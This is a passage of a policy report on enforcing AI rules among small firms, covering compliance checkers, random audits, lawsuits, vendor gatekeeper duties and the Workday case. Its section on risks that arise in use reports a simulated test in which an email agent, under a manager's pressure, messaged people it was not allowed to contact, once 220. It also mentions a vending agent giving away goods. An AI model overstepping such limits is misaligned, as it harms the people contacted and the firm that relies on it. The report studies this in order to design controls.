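| Transparency (Article 50) | 9 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 6 |
| Duties of high-risk deployers (Article 26) | 5 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 3 |
| Registration (Article 49) | 3 |

Most of the checkers can show a firm that its software is high-risk, but fewer than half cover what a deployer must then do. The European Commission's checker is among the seven that leave out Article 26.

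Only two checkers, a non-profit's questionnaire and a customised version of ChatGPT, cover both Article 26 and Article 27. The customised ChatGPT wrongly classed a system as banned when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classed the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. Today's models are stronger than either, so such errors are probably rarer now, but better models won't fill the gaps in fixed questionnaires.

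Tao and colleagues also ran six scenarios through the eight questionnaire-based checkers and analysed the 48 reports. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Only four of the eight established whether the user was a provider or a deployer. In the scenario of a shop that deploys a chatbot, one report told the user to follow Article 50(2), which applies to providers. Another checker treated any real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns police use in public places. None of the 12 checkers tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent, so a manager who misunderstands a question gets a wrong result without warning.

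The study warns of a "false sense of compliance", like the one that accessibility widgets gave website owners. It doesn't measure whether users of checkers comply more or less than other firms. In its recruitment scenario, the user is the software's provider, so the study doesn't show what results the checkers would give a small employer.

Even a crude checker could help a manager by showing that the act applies. One of the 12 checkers had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, far more than the number of phone calls any authority could answer. But a checker can't help firms that don't know there is anything to check. Tao and colleagues advise firms to treat the results only as a starting point, and recommend that regulators publish examples that software can process. An authority could use these examples to test the popular checkers and publish their errors, which would cost much less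 than correcting the same mistake at thousands of firms.

### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of deployers would give the first unbiased compliance rate for a hidden duty such as human oversight.

In Germany, the authority could draw firms at random from the business register and ask each whether it uses software to score, rank or filter applicants. If 3.2% do, as in the earlier estimate, the authority would need answers from about 3,100 firms to find 100 to audit. At ten minutes per answer and 32 hours per audit, this would take about 3,700 hours, or a quarter of a year's work for the nine inspectors assumed earlier.

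If two of the 100 firms complied, the true compliance rate would probably lie between 0.2% and 7%, and if 13 did, between 7% and 21%. A sample of 100 is therefore just large enough to separate the central estimate for oversight from the high one. The audits would also show why firms fail to comply. The authority should spend its money on letters if most had never heard of Article 26, but not if most had appointed an overseer who never changed a decision.

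Random audits can also show how well the authority chooses its other targets. Suppose random audits found 80% of firms in breach, and inspections prompted by complaints found 95%. By the formula used earlier for inspection records, a firm in breach would be 4.75 times as likely as a compliant one to face a complaint-prompted inspection (19 ÷ 4).

Critics could fairly object that inspectors would spend a quarter of their time on firms nobody has complained about. Doing the audits only every three years would reduce that share to about a twelfth on average. Firms may also hide their use of ranking software when an authority asks. A promise not to fine firms for breaches found in the sample would encourage honest answers, but it would give up whatever deterrent effect the audits had. Accurate measurement is probably worth more than that effect, since 100 audits a year would deter very few firms.

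### Letting applicants sue

Private lawsuits need no inspectors, and rejected applicants have a stronger personal interest in a case than any official. Lawsuits could also reach far more firms than inspections do. If one in 1,000 rejected applicants sued, an employer that rejected 195 people a year would have an 18% chance of facing at least one lawsuit (1 − 0.999^195). If one in 100,000 sued, the chance would be 0.2%, close to that of an inspection in Germany. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so lawmakers can't predict whether small firms would ignore a right to sue or fear it.

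A right to sue could fall hardest on employers that try to comply and make a mistake. American accessibility lawsuits suggest that lawyers would look for faults they can find cheaply and in large numbers. A missing phrase in a notice would attract more cases than careless oversight of the software, and many small firms would settle whether or not they had done anything wrong. Firms that post no notice at all might escape, because their applicants wouldn't know that software had ranked them.

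Supporters can answer that lawmakers could draft the right to sue narrowly. An applicant might first have to ask for the missing explanation or review, and could sue only if the employer did not provide it within 30 days. This would protect firms that make honest mistakes and stop most lawsuits over wording. Like any cure period, it would also weaken the incentive to comply before anyone asks.

Colorado bars private suits over its new duties but not over discrimination. In discrimination cases, state law requires the court to assign the deployer and the developer each their share of the fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. As long as a small employer uses the software as intended, the vendor can't use its standard contract to make the employer pay for the vendor's mistakes.

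## Moving duties to vendors and platforms

A law can also place a duty on the provider, vendor or platform that supplies the small firm. Many deployers buy from a few suppliers, so one change to a product can alter what thousands of firms do. Workday, an American maker of personnel software, says that more than 11,500 organisations use its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An inspector who checked 50 of them a year would need 230 years to reach them all. If the inspector instead spent a year examining Workday's default settings and records, one correction to the product could reach every customer that uses it. Many of Workday's customers are large, but the arithmetic is similar for vendors that sell to small firms.

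### When gatekeepers work

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out the theory of gatekeeper liability behind this approach. Such liability penalises private parties who fail to disrupt someone else's misconduct when they could do so by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants, whose help a company often needs to commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to internet companies and quoted Kraakman's four conditions for imposing gatekeeper liability. The table paraphrases these conditions and applies them to vendors of hiring software.

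| Kraakman's condition | Vendors of hiring software |
|---|---|
| Penalties that the state can realistically impose don't deter serious misconduct | Holds for small employers, since the German authority could check about 0.3% of small AI users a year |
| The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act | Mostly holds, because employers pay the vendor and rejected applicants don't |
| The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could buy from | Holds for notices and logs, but an employer may switch to a laxer product |
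| The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost | Holds for settings and clicks, but not for the quality of a manager's judgment |

Placing duties on vendors has a serious weakness, which is that employers can switch products. If one vendor makes managers open ten low-ranked applications before rejecting anyone, a competitor can advertise that it doesn't. Managers can also avoid the step by pasting CVs into a general chatbot. The duty therefore has to bind all vendors of similar products at once.

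Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, argue that market incentives alone won't make platforms such as Amazon and Facebook prevent enough harm, because the victims are often outside the platform's network and many wrongdoers can't pay for the harm they cause. Automated monitoring has also made prevention more feasible. They argue that lawmakers' long-standing fear of discouraging innovation should affect the choice between fault-based and strict liability, and the size of damages, but doesn't justify immunity. They mainly discuss bad actors, whereas most small employers that break AI rules probably don't know they are breaking them. But these employers can't pay large damages either, and the people they harm are not the vendor's customers.

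In Kraakman's terms, a vendor acting as a gatekeeper is a "bouncer" when it closes an account, a "whistleblower" when it reports a customer to the authority, and a "chaperone" when it uses a continuing relationship to monitor and influence the customer. Subscription software suits the chaperone role well. For example, the vendor could warn a manager who has opened none of the low-ranked applications. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent parties. Here, careful employers would have to click through the same warnings.

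### Payment cards and consent tools

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard contractually require the banks that process card payments to include security rules in their own contracts with merchants. A café that wants to take cards must accept these rules, known as PCI DSS, even if no law requires it. Small merchants usually assess their own compliance with a yearly questionnaire.

These contracts reach almost every merchant that takes cards, but many organisations don't stay compliant. Verizon, which assesses organisations against the standard, found that 48.4% of those it inspected maintained full compliance in 2015, 55.4% in 2016 and 52.5% in 2017, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The figure in Verizon's 2020 report was 27.9%, according to Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data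 secure*. An earlier Digital Transactions article reports that 80% failed an interim assessment, and quotes Verizon's warning that a pass proves only that a company could "demonstrate compliance at that moment".

Verizon's figures describe organisations that had a professional assessment, so they are weak evidence about cafés. A café has fewer systems to secure, but its owner also has less expertise and often nobody to check the questionnaire. The card networks have a strong threat, since a shop that can't take cards loses customers. If many assessed organisations still fall short of full compliance despite this threat, a clause in an AI vendor's terms of service is unlikely to do better by itself.

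Payment companies can help more by handling card data themselves. When an online shop sends customers to a payment company's own page to pay, the shop never sees the card number. The shop then has far fewer security rules to follow, because the payment company does most of the security work.

When a website owner installs a ready-made cookie consent pop-up, the vendor's default settings largely determine what visitors see. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British sites that used one of five leading consent tools, and found that about 600 fell short of the minimal legal conditions. The five vendors could have fixed most of those faults by making a lawful design compulsory. Nouwens and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators concentrate on these vendors.

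The vendors had little commercial reason to do so. In an experiment, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" option from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Websites that earn money from tracking want more consent, and they choose which tool to buy.

Even a compulsory design would fix only what visitors see. A tool can display a "reject" button, but the site must also connect that button to the code that sets the cookies, and many sites fail to do so. A better tool also has no effect on sites that haven't installed one.

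### What AI vendors must do, and could do

The EU's AI Act already places most of the technical work on providers. The provider of a high-risk system must design it to keep logs automatically, write instructions for deployers and make human oversight possible. A 30-person firm that rents the software can't do any of this itself. If the vendor does the work badly, every customer has the same problem.

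The EU divided responsibility between providers and deployers more explicitly in its 2026 ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under the Digital Omnibus, a provider may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material unless the system has reasonable safeguards. These could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting certain uses and detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make such material. A small design studio that uses an image generator lawfully therefore doesn't have to judge whether the provider's safeguards are good enough.

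Colorado relies more on documents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must give deployers information including the technology's intended uses, its known risks and limitations, the categories of training data as far as the developer knows them, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also supply the information deployers need for their own notices and tell them about important updates. These documents help a manager who reads them, but the manager still has to handle the notices and the review. The act also exempts developers who have no actual knowledge that their technology is used in a covered system, so the maker of a general chatbot may have no duties when a small firm uses it to rank CVs.

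A vendor could go further by automating these duties. When an employer switches on ranking, the software could add the public notice to the application form. It could also put the required explanation in each rejection email and store the logs for as long as the law requires. The 30-person firm would then send its 195 explanations a year without anyone having to remember to do it.

In the earlier estimate for the chatbot notice, compliance rose about fourfold when half of the remaining firms had built-in notices. Human oversight would gain much less from built-in tools, because a vendor can provide the review screen but can't make the manager think about what it shows.

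Vendors also know which customers use which features, information that inspectors and researchers lack. In the lawsuit discussed below, Workday distinguished 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature from nearly 500 that hadn't. If vendors had to report such lists, as employers report wages to tax authorities, regulators would have a register of deployers without relying on small firms to know they should register.

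Vendors that run models on their own servers can also set usage policies that forbid certain uses, look for signs of violations and suspend the accounts responsible. This works best for misuse that leaves a trace in the account, such as repeated requests for banned images. A policy that requires "human review" of hiring decisions is harder to enforce, because a manager who reviews the model's output may send the same requests as one who doesn't. There seem to be no public figures on how often vendors suspend small firms for breaking such rules.

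### The lawsuit against Workday

Courts may also hold vendors responsible for what their products do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in California in 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. The court rejected their argument that Workday is an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because the customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

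In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. More than 15,000 have joined. In 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability.

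On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the features and whom to reject, so the court would have to judge Workday's role job by job. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

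If the plaintiffs win, vendors will have a strong reason to test their products for bias, and small employers will benefit without doing anything. If the court agrees that it must examine each job separately, suing the vendor will be almost as much work as suing the employers. Either way, the dispute over who was scored shows why logs matter, since an applicant can't prove that software ranked an application unless the employer or the vendor kept a record.

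### Risks that arise in use

Some harm depends on how a firm uses a system, and no vendor can test for every use in advance. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that this is a particular problem with agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with little supervision. The AI Act is based on the assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between provider and deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues think that making providers disclose more doesn't resolve split responsibility. They describe an agent that the AI company Anthropic set up to run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

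Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested a small-firm version of this problem by simulating a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a part-time compliance consultant and 415 invented contact records. An agent had to email quarterly results to clients. Only current clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing were eligible, which left 14 people in the main test. A simulated manager then sent six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to contact anyone ineligible.

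In one set-up, the agent's instructions included the three limits. In the other, they described only its job of helping with client communications and quarterly reporting, as a busy manager might write them. When the limits were left out, the agent contacted people outside the eligible group in 13 of 15 runs. In the worst run, it emailed 220 people, including 131 with no demonstrable marketing consent, whom it would be an offence to contact in Hong Kong. The abstract gives the share of the 220 without consent as 94%, but 131 is about 60%. The higher figure matches the share who were ineligible for any reason.

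The paper is also inconsistent about how often the agent broke the limits when its instructions stated them, giving 2 of 15 runs in the abstract and 4 of 15 in a results table. Elsewhere, Voroshilov reports that breaches rose from two to four when the manager sent six messages instead of three, so the lower figure probably comes from the three-message test. The fair comparison is therefore 4 against 13. If stating the limits had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries.

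This is one author's test on a fictional firm, with invented records and messages. Nearly all the runs used DeepSeek's chat model. Voroshilov repeated the failure condition only twice on GPT-4o and stopped both runs early, though in one of them the agent had already emailed 28 ineligible people. Voroshilov also designed the remedy being tested and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The test shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens at real firms.

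Each email was correct and well written, so a compliance officer who read them afterwards would have found nothing wrong unless they also checked the recipients.

### Limits at set-up

A vendor could refuse to activate an email agent until the customer specifies who it may contact. This would partly answer the objection about use, because every customer must complete set-up, including those that have never heard of the law. Voroshilov tested four controls that such a product could include: stated limits, a search tool that returns only eligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. With all four, the agent contacted no ineligible people in any of 15 runs, and it reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of them.

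The tests don't establish Voroshilov's conclusion that each control is sufficient by itself. Stated limits alone failed in 4 of 15 runs, the log changed no behaviour, and no test used the restricted search alone. The evidence is strongest for the check before sending. Used with only the log, it blocked 2 to 12 attempts per run and let no improper email through, although in two runs the agent then emailed nobody.

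The vendor would still depend on the customer's answers, and a manager in a hurry could enter "all contacts" to finish the form. The firm's records might also be wrong. Even when nobody pressured the agent, about 10% of recipients couldn't be shown to be eligible because duplicate records contradicted each other. A vendor could reduce both problems with cautious defaults, such as excluding anyone whose consent is missing or disputed and asking for confirmation when a list suddenly grows from 14 people to 220.

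Recruitment software could similarly ask for a reviewer's name before ranking anyone, and hold back rejections until that person has opened a sample of low-ranked applications. Article 14 of the AI Act takes a similar approach by requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in oversight measures where feasible or identify measures for the deployer to take. But a general email agent usually isn't high-risk, so the article wouldn't normally cover a case like Voroshilov's.

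### Where vendor control runs out

Anyone can download some capable AI models and run them on their own computers. The developer then can't see how they are used, suspend an account or force an update. Zittrain described the same difficulty with file sharing, where newer networks had no central service for a court to shut down. A furniture maker will probably buy a product that another company has built on a model rather than run its own. That company can still be the gatekeeper, but it may also be a small firm that doesn't know the rules.

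Upstream duties also give vendors more power over their customers. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how American regulators already require large firms to reserve the right in their contracts to inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. This helps regulators with few staff, but Van Loo warns that a poorly designed system creates "unaccountable authority". A small employer that loses its recruitment account while hiring may have no practical way to appeal. A law could require vendors to give reasons, allow time to correct a fault and offer a human review, similar to the protections Colorado gives job applicants.

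Closer supervision also reduces privacy for managers and candidates. To judge whether a manager reviewed applications properly, a vendor might want to record every click or read the manager's notes about candidates. It could collect much less by counting how many low-ranked applications the manager opened and how many decisions changed. The authority could see the totals and request details only when it investigates.

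Vendors may also care more about avoiding blame than preventing harm. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this among the known flaws of gatekeeper liability, along with gatekeepers' financial dependence on the clients they monitor. A vendor could forbid hiring uses in its terms, leave its ranking feature easy to use for hiring, and point to the terms when something goes wrong. Even in Colorado, which limits the use of contracts to shift blame, developers generally aren't liable for discrimination when a deployer goes beyond the intended or documented use. Vendors therefore have considerable influence over their own liability, because they write the documentation.

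Hiring an outside auditor doesn't necessarily help. *Compliance Gatekeepers* reports that firms paid to check other companies' compliance rarely face lawsuits, even after huge failures, and that the managers who hire them may not want strict checks. An authority that relies on vendors would have to test some products itself.

### Harms that add up and harms from a single failure

The value of partial compliance depends on the harm. Some harms add up across deployers. If 1,000 employers must each give applicants an explanation and 500 do, about half of the applicants benefit, and each additional employer that complies helps more of them. Other harms are so large that a single failure is the main concern, such as one deployer's agent giving a criminal group working instructions for a biological weapon.

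Suppose that 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of failure in a given year and fail independently. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. To bring it down to 1%, each deployer's chance of failure would have to fall to about 0.001%. The next table assumes a 0.1% chance of failure for a deployer that follows the rules and a 1% chance for one that ignores them.

| Share of 1,000 deployers that comply | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
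|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 85% |
| 100% | 1 | 63% |

Raising compliance from zero to 50% prevents nearly half of the expected failures, which is a large gain if each failure means a few unfair rejections. But the increase barely changes the chance of at least one failure. Even full compliance leaves that chance at 63%, so better enforcement against deployers isn't enough if one failure would be catastrophic.

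Moving the duty to vendors and platforms reduces the number of organisations that must comply. If ten model developers, each 99% reliable, control access to a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. That is far lower than the near certainty of a failure among many small deployers, but still much too high when a failure could be catastrophic, so each developer would need several safeguards that don't fail together. Once a model with the capability can be downloaded, there is no limit on the number of people who must use it safely.

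However, everyday harms can be worse when many deployers rely on the same vendor. If 1,000 employers make separate mistakes, an applicant unfairly rejected by one can try another, but if they all use the same faulty ranking product, every one of them may reject the applicant. A vendor's product therefore needs much more testing than any one customer's use of it.

| Strategy | Can it tolerate partial compliance by deployers? |
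|---|---|
| Notices and explanations | Yes, since each firm that complies helps its own applicants |
| Human review and staff training | Yes, but people at the other firms stay unprotected |
| Reports of faults in shared products | Yes, if the fault affects many firms |
| Reports of rare, serious incidents | No, because the only firm that saw the incident may not report it |
| Bias tests of a shared product | Yes, if the vendor does the testing |
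| Blocking access to catastrophic capabilities | No, so the controls must sit with model developers and others who control access |

Incident reports appear twice in the table because their value depends on how many firms see the same fault. If a fault affects 100 deployers and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the authority has an 87% chance of receiving at least one report (1 − 0.98^100). If the fault affects one deployer, the chance is 2%. A reporting duty can therefore expose a defect in popular software even if nearly every small firm ignores it, provided the few that report know what to look for.
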